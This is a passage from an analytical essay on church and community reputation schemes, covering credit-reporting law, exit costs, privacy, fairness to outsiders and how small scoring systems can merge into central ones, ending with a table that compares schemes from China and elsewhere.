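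Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a consumer reporting agency is anyone who regularly assembles or evaluates information about people in order to supply consumer reports to others, whether for fees, for dues or "on a cooperative nonprofit basis". The Act has no general exemption for churches. A congregation would probably qualify as an agency if its member businesses shared the cost of checking applicants. It would have a better argument that it isn't one if it charged nothing and the businesses contributed nothing.

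The congregation could also argue that it was reporting only what it had seen for itself. The Act excludes reports that contain only the reporter's own "transactions or experiences" with the person, which could cover attendance at the congregation's services. The exclusion would not cover convictions, because that information comes from the courts.

If the congregation certified only attendance, it might avoid the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but employers would be using an openly religious test. If it certified only a clean criminal record, Ruth could get a certificate, but the congregation would look more like an ordinary background-checking company.

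How the certificate reaches a business could also matter. If the congregation gives Tom a letter and he decides who sees it, the congregation can argue that it supplied nothing to a third party. That argument would be much weaker if employers could look him up in an online directory, and a notice telling them not to use the directory for hiring might not help. The website Spokeo, which sold personal profiles to recruiters, added such a disclaimer, but the Federal Trade Commission still brought a case against it, which Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle in 2012.

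In Hall's network, a report used only to decide on a business loan might fall outside the Act. But he also wants members to use trace data when they hire, and the Act covers reports used for employment. The network's operator could therefore become a consumer reporting agency because of its job-matching, even if its lending alone would not make it one.

If the congregation were an agency, it would have to follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible, show people their files and normally investigate disputes within 30 days. An employer would need an applicant's written permission before getting a report, and would have to give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. These rules would help someone who lost a job because the congregation confused him with a convicted man of the same name, but not Tom so much, because his conviction is real and the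 Act sets no time limit on reporting convictions.

Stricter rules apply when an agency interviews someone's friends or neighbours about their character, as elders might do to provide "relational context". The person must usually be told about the inquiry and can ask what it covers. The Act also covers spoken reports, so elders who regularly vouched for members by telephone could come under it even if they kept no files.

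## Whether local and voluntary schemes carry smaller risks

American law lets a congregation judge its own members much more freely than it lets a member's bakery judge job applicants. People who favour community-run schemes tend to think this is right, because they expect a congregation to do less harm than a government that keeps the same kind of record. Their argument has five premises:

1. Members can leave, so the group can't force much on them.
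2. A small group holds less data than a state.
3. The group's penalties stay inside the group.
4. Members share the norms by which the group judges them.
5. Many schemes exist, so one group's error isn't final.

Most of the five premises become less true as a scheme becomes more useful. All five are true of three neighbours who swap gardening for lifts and keep a ledger, but few people would build a social credit scheme for that. People want a scheme that helps a window washer get a loan or a stranger find a flat.

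"Local" and "voluntary" are also different things. Xinqi's village scheme is local, but households have no obvious way to opt out of it. Sesame Credit was at least officially voluntary, but it had users all over China.

### The most a scheme can demand

Suppose a scheme asks a member to do something she would rather not do, such as give up her Saturdays. She can obey, refuse and take the penalty, or leave the scheme. If she chooses whichever costs her least, she will obey only when obeying costs less than the penalty and less than leaving. The most the scheme can demand of her is therefore

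$$D = \min(P, E)$$

Here $P$ is the penalty, including any reward she would lose, and $E$ is her exit cost. Both stand for the amount she would pay to avoid them. With invented figures:

| Scheme | Penalty | Exit cost | Most it can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby club | €200 | €50 | €50 |
| Close-knit sect | €30,000 | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| State | €3,000 | €80,000 | €3,000 |

A sports club can ban a member from competitions for a season, but she could join another club for €50. A sect that expels and shuns people who disobey may also shun anyone who resigns, as Jehovah's Witnesses do, so members can't avoid the penalty by leaving. A state can take away a resident's heating discount and bar her from fast trains. She could escape these penalties by emigrating, but hardly anyone would emigrate over them.

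In this example the sect can demand ten times as much as the state. But a state can raise its penalty, so sects aren't more dangerous than states in general. If the state threatened her with a prison sentence that she would pay €200,000 to avoid, it could demand up to €80,000, and more if it also closed the border. The sect would gain nothing by threatening a penalty above €30,000, because she would leave first.

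Members of a group rely mostly on being able to leave, while residents of a state rely mostly on legal limits to its penalties. A group that is hard to leave and has no such limits offers neither protection. *An Organizational Coase Theorem*, a paper on how organisations exercise authority, describes a similar trade-off, in which constitutional constraints increase as leaving becomes harder. A congregation that employs half its members probably needs an appeals panel, which a choir can probably do without.

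The limit applies to each demand separately. If the state has ten rules, each with a €3,000 penalty, obeying them all could cost her up to €30,000, and the only other limit on the total is her exit cost. A long list of small penalties, such as Meritown's 265, can therefore shape someone's life as much as one severe threat.

The calculation also assumes that somebody will catch her. If the state notices one breach in ten, and she judges risks by their average cost, its €3,000 penalty counts as only €300. Small groups often need no cameras because their members already watch one another. Members of a sect who meet every week might notice nine breaches in ten, which would reduce the €30,000 only to €27,000.

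### Who can afford to leave

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas has given the best-known defence of relying on exit. In *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?* (2001), he argues that a group's leaders have legitimate power only while members acquiesce, and that members always keep the right to leave. He would give groups no subsidies or exemptions from the law, but he would not let the state reform them, even if most outsiders found their customs abhorrent.

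The feminist political philosopher Susan Moller Okin had already criticised an earlier version of this view in *Feminism and Multiculturalism* (1998). She objects that people may acquiesce because they have no power, or because their families have taught them since birth that they are inferior. One of her examples is forced marriage, which Kukathas would have a court annul if the bride asked. Okin replies that a family can make it extremely hard for a daughter to ask, so in practice parents may coerce her if they can get away with it.

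Children are the hardest case for anyone who relies on members' freedom to leave, because children can't leave and adults decide what they learn. Okin discusses ultra-Orthodox Jewish schools in Israel, where boys learned almost no secular subjects beyond elementary arithmetic. Girls got a broader education, but it prepared them to support their husbands' religious study and bring up many children. A boy with a gift for music could leave at 18, but with few qualifications for doing anything else. Her later article on "realistic rights of exit", *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), develops the point that girls and women often lack what they need to leave.

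Exit costs can therefore differ greatly within one group. Suppose a plumber with customers all over town would lose €8,000 by leaving his congregation, while his wife, who has never had a paid job and whose friends are all members, would lose €50,000. If the penalties are severe enough, the congregation can demand about six times as much of her under the same rules.

In *Living According to Conscience*, the philosophers Baccarini and Perhat (2021) examine Fatima, a character from Kukathas's later book *The Liberal Archipelago*. She is a wife and mother who has no wish to leave her village, and Kukathas counts her as free even if she doesn't know that leaving is possible. Baccarini and Perhat invent a second woman, Meliha, who hates the same kind of life but has never heard of anywhere better. Nobody is stopping her from leaving, but she can't choose a place she doesn't know about. Even if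 she heard of one, she might not survive the journey, and she lacks the skills she would need there. They conclude that a right to leave requires information about alternatives and a realistic chance of a decent life.

Kukathas replies that every choice means giving something up. An employer who raises someone's wages gives her more to lose by resigning, and does nothing wrong. Baccarini and Perhat answer that Meliha's prospects outside her community are all miserable because of the community's own practices. This distinction is useful for judging credit schemes. A lending circle that offers excellent loans gives members more to lose by leaving, as the employer does, whereas one that tells members to drop their outside friends is closer to Meliha's village.

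In *Religion and the Family* (2016), the economist James Choy models how a community can make it harder for its members to leave. He studied the Amish, a Christian group in North America who limit their use of modern technology. Amish children leave school by 14, and adults may not use cars or many electric tools, which lowers what they can earn. Parents disinherit children who leave the community. In Choy's account, loving parents would find it hard to disinherit a child on their own, so the community puts pressure on them.

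Disinheritance doesn't deter the child of poor parents, so some Amish communities also shun those who leave. Suppose a son could earn an extra €40,000 over his life by leaving but would lose an inheritance of €25,000, so that he would be €15,000 better off if he left. If every household would also shun him, and he would pay €20,000 to avoid that, he is better off staying. Choy supports the model with sociological accounts and a directory of nearly all the Amish in Holmes County, Ohio. Amish people would explain shunning by their faith, and that may be why they do it, even if Choy is right about its effects.

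Choy also cites research on Israeli kibbutzim and Indian castes, where richer households subsidised poorer ones and the poorer households found ways to make it hard for the richer ones to leave. The same could happen in Jordan Hall's church network, where members would have the most reason to keep a window washer who prospers and helps to fund other people's loans.

The Amish give their teenagers an unusual chance to compare life inside and outside the community. At 16 they enter *rumspringa*, a period of a year or more in which they may drive cars, drink and listen to rock music before deciding whether to be baptized. This gives them much more choice than Meliha has, although a teenager who left school at 14 is poorly placed to judge the outside world. In *Consenting Adults?*, the political scientist Mazie (2005) concludes that the option of leaving is a "deeply flawed" test of whether a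 state should accommodate a group. He thinks people who emphasise tolerance underestimate what a meaningful right to leave requires, while those who emphasise autonomy underestimate how much the state would have to interfere to provide it.

Kukathas's best argument is that elites who dominate a group are also well placed to capture a government, and that officials may do worse than elders. Australian governments took Aboriginal children of mixed descent from their families for decades, mostly with good intentions and with terrible results. He also points out that dismissing women's stated preferences as the product of upbringing takes away their voice too. But Kukathas concedes that his kind of toleration leaves elites dominating the masses and families bullying their daughters. He argues that a state strong enough to prevent this would be more dangerous, but that does not mean members of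 small groups are safe.

A government can help unhappy members of a congregation without policing it or telling them to leave. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, argues that scholars have treated state intervention and exit rights as the only two options because they overlooked the state's own part in making women and girls vulnerable inside minority groups. A government could, for example, offer adult education and emergency housing to anyone who needs them. For a church lending scheme, the equivalent might be a public loan fund open to people who have left. Such measures make leaving easier and don't require anyone to inspect what the elders do.

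### Two philosophers on scoring citizens

Being able to leave might not be enough if there is something wrong with scoring people itself. *A Dystopian Future?* (Orgad and Reijers, 2019), a collection of short essays about China's system, begins with two philosophers who disagree about this.

Wessel Reijers objects that a social credit score combines many kinds of conduct into a judgement of who a person is, as a citizen rather than as, for example, a driver. He doubts that this can make anyone virtuous. Following Aristotle, he holds that a courageous person acts for the sake of acting courageously, whereas a scored person helps her neighbours for the points. He also draws on Hannah Arendt, who thought people show civic virtue by standing out, sometimes by doing what nobody expected. An operator has to list good deeds in advance, so it will tend to reward conformity. Once train tickets depend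 on the score, maintaining it becomes a necessity, like earning a living, and leaves people less free to take part in politics.

Jens van 't Klooster replies that critics should examine markets just as closely. Markets also shape how people behave, often reward hard work poorly and give large advantages to people with rich parents. Philosophers as different as John Rawls and Friedrich Hayek have accepted that markets don't reward virtue, so he thinks it unfair to condemn social credit for also failing to do so. A democratic society could decide together what deserved a reward and keep the rewards proportionate. He takes the lack of appeals, the surveillance and the opaque rules in China seriously, but blames them on the political institutions around the scheme.

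His comparison is an effective answer to anyone who thinks flats and loans are already distributed neutrally. It is a weaker defence of scoring character, because a D rating is an official judgement that a cleaner is a bad citizen, and her low wage isn't. He also expects a score to predict conduct, which a points tariff doesn't do. He is too harsh on China about appeals, since the courts' 2017 rules already let listed debtors ask for a review.

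Both philosophers offer tests that a small scheme can fail. Reijers accepts that scoring is less troubling when it covers few activities or only one role. By that test, a time bank is less troubling than Meritown, but a driver's penalty points are also less troubling than the Latter-day Saints' temple recommend, which covers belief, sex, money and drink. If van 't Klooster is right that the surrounding institutions matter most, a city with published rules and independent courts might run a better scheme than three unaccountable elders.

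### What neighbours know and whom they tell

In Nissenbaum's account of privacy, information remains subject to the norms of the setting where someone shared it. Suppose Clara tells the treasurer of her choir that she can't pay this term's fee because her husband has lost his job. The treasurer respects those norms by using the information to waive the fee, but breaks them by passing it on to Clara's landlord, even though it is true. Clara shared it to get help with a fee, and the landlord may use it to decide whether to renew her lease.

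A small group holds less data in total. If a choir knows 200 things about each of its 40 members, it holds 8,000 facts, while a city with 20 entries on each of a million residents holds 20 million. A thief would rather have the city's database. But a member's privacy depends on what people know about her, and in this example the choir knows ten times as much about each member as the city does about each resident. It probably also knows more intimate things, such as how she gets on with her husband.

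Clara is usually protected because neighbours aren't very good at passing information on. They forget, they get embarrassed, and people in the next town aren't interested. The certificates that Weber's Baptists carried to a new congregation recorded only that they were in good standing. States also have trouble passing information on, as the gaps in China's blacklist databases show, but they can spend money on fixing this and order their agencies to cooperate.

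An app can hold the same intimate details that neighbours know, without the limits of their memory and reach. If the treasurer types "fee waived, husband unemployed" into a membership system that several groups share, the entry doesn't fade, and a stranger can read it in seconds. It also looks more trustworthy than gossip, although it may only record gossip. The idea of using feedback from CENTs as a job reference would have extended this to employers.

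Letting Clara own her record and decide who sees it would stop the treasurer from telling the landlord, but the landlord could still ask Clara. In Orgad and Reijers's collection, the legal scholar Primavera de Filippi warns that people who hide their activities lose the rewards, and that others may treat their silence as a sign that they are bad citizens.

Suppose ten people apply for a flat, each with a different score from 1 to 10, and the landlord lets them choose whether to show it. If nobody does, he assumes each is average, at 5.5. Everyone with 6 or more then has a reason to show their score. The five who stay silent now average 3, so those with 4 and 5 show theirs too. The remaining three average 2, so the applicant with 3 shows theirs, and then the one with 2 does the same. The landlord ends up knowing all ten scores without demanding any.

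In practice, some applicants would have no score, and the landlord couldn't distinguish them from people hiding a low one. This makes it slightly safer for low scorers to withhold their scores. But it is unfair to someone like Ruth, who lacks her neighbours' certificate of good standing only because she worships elsewhere.

If a group keeps no written records, none can be passed to outsiders, but members also have no file to correct. A better compromise may be a record that covers one subject, expires, and stays with the group that made it. A time bank's ledger is already close to this, as long as the group doesn't show it to landlords.

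### Where a penalty stops

Penalties stay inside a group most reliably when members depend on it for only one thing. CENTs locks the account of a member who owes too much, but she can still buy groceries with ordinary money. In Bangladesh, neighbours could take the cow, or even the house, of a woman who fell behind on a group loan. In a sense that penalty stayed inside the group, but it affected almost every part of her life.

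Chinese officials needed a memorandum between 44 bodies to organise joint punishment for debtors. A village can punish someone jointly without a formal agreement, because the same few people may be her relatives, customers and landlords, and they can learn by word of mouth that she has fallen out with the committee.

Schemes meant to impress outsiders have a further difficulty. A group that vouches for its good members to the whole town can't keep its bad opinions private, because townspeople will notice who has no certificate. If the Baptists had expelled Weber's banker, he would have lost customers of other religions too.

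Defenders can answer, as the majority of Norway's Supreme Court did, that members have a right to choose their own company. That argument is convincing when one friend decides to stop calling, but less so when elders can discipline friends for staying in touch.

A community group cannot lawfully imprison anyone, which is a very important difference from a state. A member whose neighbours take her property can, at least in principle, go to the police. But courts don't always compensate people for what they lose when a group expels them. In 1970 Canada's Supreme Court refused to give expelled Hutterites, who hold their property in common, any share of the colony assets they had spent years helping to build.

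### Fairness to members and to outsiders

Adult members of a religious group have often accepted its rules in a way that city residents haven't. According to Choy, an Amish district changes its rules only if all its adult members, including women, agree, although the bishop has extra influence because he sets the agenda. Nobody in Meritown had a veto over the points tariff. Still, people who vote in front of their neighbours may go along with things they dislike, much as some villagers did in Xinqi.

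Shared norms can make a scheme fairer among its members. A city might reward volunteering only on Saturdays, which would exclude Jews who observe the Sabbath, but a synagogue would not make that mistake. People with similar lives are also more likely to find a rule equally easy to follow.

But a group can agree on unequal norms. In Orgad and Reijers's collection, the philosopher Mirjam Müller considers whether a scheme could help women by giving points for care work, which markets often don't pay for. She is sceptical, because women might earn the points and still do all the caring. She argues that much depends on who decides what earns points. For example, a congregation that allows only men to be elders may regularly praise a mother for her childcare without asking why her husband has recorded none.

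People who know one another don't always treat each other fairly either. In Longshan, the organisers' acquaintances had an advantage. A small group may judge a member's circumstances more accurately than a ministry, but it also gives friends more opportunities to help each other.

Shared norms can make matters worse for outsiders, even if members of a group treat all their fellow members identically. Suppose 20 members of a congregation and 20 outsiders each want one of the 20 flats for rent in a town. Landlords who belong to the congregation own 12 of the flats and rent only to fellow members. The other landlords own 8 and choose at random among the 8 members and 20 outsiders still looking. On average, members get about 14 flats and outsiders about 6, whereas equal treatment would have given each group 10.

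Outsiders could set up their own scheme. If the other landlords also preferred their own group, outsiders would get 8 flats instead of about 6, but they would still be behind because their group owns less property. Anyone who belonged to neither group would get nothing. Community schemes therefore tend to help most when the community already has resources to share.

State schemes can also exclude people, as Xiamen did when it left recent migrants out of its score. A scheme that covers everyone at least can't refuse someone for belonging to a particular church, unless its operator adds religion to the rules.

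### How small schemes become one large one

The strongest argument for having many schemes is that they can correct each other. Kukathas values a variety of groups because it keeps power from concentrating, and some anarchists hope reputation will do the same. *Reputation Markets*, an essay from the anarchist think tank C4SS, favours many overlapping, competing systems, so that people can see a bad score in one area in the context of the rest. The essay acknowledges the dangers, including cheating and discrimination against people who behave unusually, but points out that people already judge one another constantly.

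Suppose an honest woman applies to five lending circles, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking her a cheat. How safe she is depends on how the circles share information:

| What the circles do | Chance that all five refuse her |
|---|---|
| Decide independently | 1 in 100,000 |
| Copy the first circle's decision | 10 per cent |
| Refuse anyone whom any circle has refused | 41 per cent |

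When the five circles decide independently, an applicant is wrongly excluded from all of them only if every circle makes the same mistake. If the other four copy the first circle's decision, her risk is the same as under a single central office. The risk is higher still if the circles share every refusal and all act on it, because one mistake by any of the five then excludes her from them all. If each circle independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing her, the chance that at least one does so is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41 per cent, about four times the risk under one central scheme with the same error rate.

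The circles still have a good reason to link up. Suppose each of five circles spots a real cheat 60 per cent of the time. He has a 92 per cent chance of getting into at least one if they decide separately, but only a 1 per cent chance if they honour each other's refusals. A group whose members have lost money to someone will naturally want to warn the next group, and keeping quiet about violence would be irresponsible. For much the same reason, the network that CENTs belongs to can bar a member who abused the system from all its other exchanges. A group could instead pass on a warning with its evidence and let the next group decide, which would preserve some independence but take more work.

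Copied warnings can also look like independent evidence. C4SS praises Secure Scuttlebutt, a social network without a central server, because users can see whom others have blocked. A user may reasonably avoid a man if several women she trusts have blocked him. But if the first woman blocked him over a misunderstanding and eleven others copied her, the twelve blocks reflect only one woman's experience. The user can't tell how many of the twelve ever met him.

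Averaging produces a central score more openly. Imagine an app that collects Clara's ratings from five groups:

| Group | Rating out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Choir | 90 |
| Time bank | 80 |
| Lending circle | 40 |
| Tenants' association | 85 |
| Sports club | 75 |
| **Average** | **74** |

A landlord who accepts only applicants with scores of 75 or more will reject her, even though the tenants' association, which knows most about how she treats a flat, rated her at 85. None of the groups did anything wrong or intended its rating for the landlord. The app's designer has become an operator by deciding that being late for football practice should count as much as paying the rent.

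Companies have already tried to combine reputations. In Orgad and Reijers's collection, the legal scholars Siems and Mac Sithigh mention Traity, which offered to gather a user's reputation from different sources. It once worked with Trustbond, an Australian scheme that used social media and sharing-economy data to offer cheaper alternatives to rental deposits. Siems and Mac Sithigh argue that if Western rating systems consolidated, the outcome would depend largely on how governments regulated them.

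C4SS imagines many apps competing to be the central source for reputation organisations. Competition might keep their operators honest for a while, but landlords would choose the app and tenants would have to accept that choice. Landlords also have a reason to choose the app that covers the most applicants, which gives every group a reason to send its ratings there. This is the "gravitational pull" that Cristianini and Scantamburlo described. A landlord with forty applicants is unlikely to read each person's ratings in context when he can sort the applicants by one number.

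Many schemes can also depend on the same software. If a hundred congregations keep their records with one company, a change to its default settings affects all of them, even though each has its own elders and rules. Human Passport already has this kind of influence over the organisations that use its scores.

### The main cases compared

Bologna's wallet, Hall's network and hiring by Ethos score are plans or hopes, so their entries in this table describe what their designers proposed. For each case, the table lists only the main thing a person would lose by leaving.

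| Case | Operator | Exit cost | Spillover | Appeal | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court list of defaulters | Chinese courts | Emigration | Wide: debts affect travel, jobs and schooling | To the same court, then the next one up | Debtors and their children |
| "Meritown" | City office | Moving away | Wide: petitions and traffic offences affect perks | Online | Petitioners and rural residents |
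| Xinqi village points | Village committee, guided by officials | Leaving the village | Moderate: petitions affect shop rewards | Independent monitors, added later | Families who object to official plans |
| Sesame Credit | Ant | Waived deposits and other perks | Moderate: shopping data affects rentals | Difficult, because the formula is secret | Users enrolled without realising it |
| Bologna's wallet | City council | Discounts | Small: fines affect theatre tickets | Data protection authority | People with fewer ways to earn points |
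| Temple recommend | Latter-day Saint leaders | Temple rites and, for some, a job | Moderate: belief affects Church employment | Weak, since two leaders must both approve | Members who lose their faith, and their families |
| Jehovah's Witnesses | Congregation elders | Friends and much family contact | Wide: belief affects social life | Can apply to return | People who leave, especially the young |
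| CENTs | Local exchange | Unused credits | Small, unless the whole network bars someone | Can ask for a higher debt limit | Other members, if a debtor leaves |
| Group lending in Bangladesh, 1990s | Lenders and groups of borrowers | Future loans and neighbours' goodwill | Wide: debts affect homes and reputations | Often only the loan officer | Women who fall behind |
| Ethos | Company, with votes by users | No real exit, since it scores people who never joined | Moderate: reviews affect trading and perhaps hiring | Vote by other users | The accused and people who praised them |
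| Hall's network | Churches and investors | Depends on the church | Moderate: business records affect hiring | None described | Outsiders and members with weak records |
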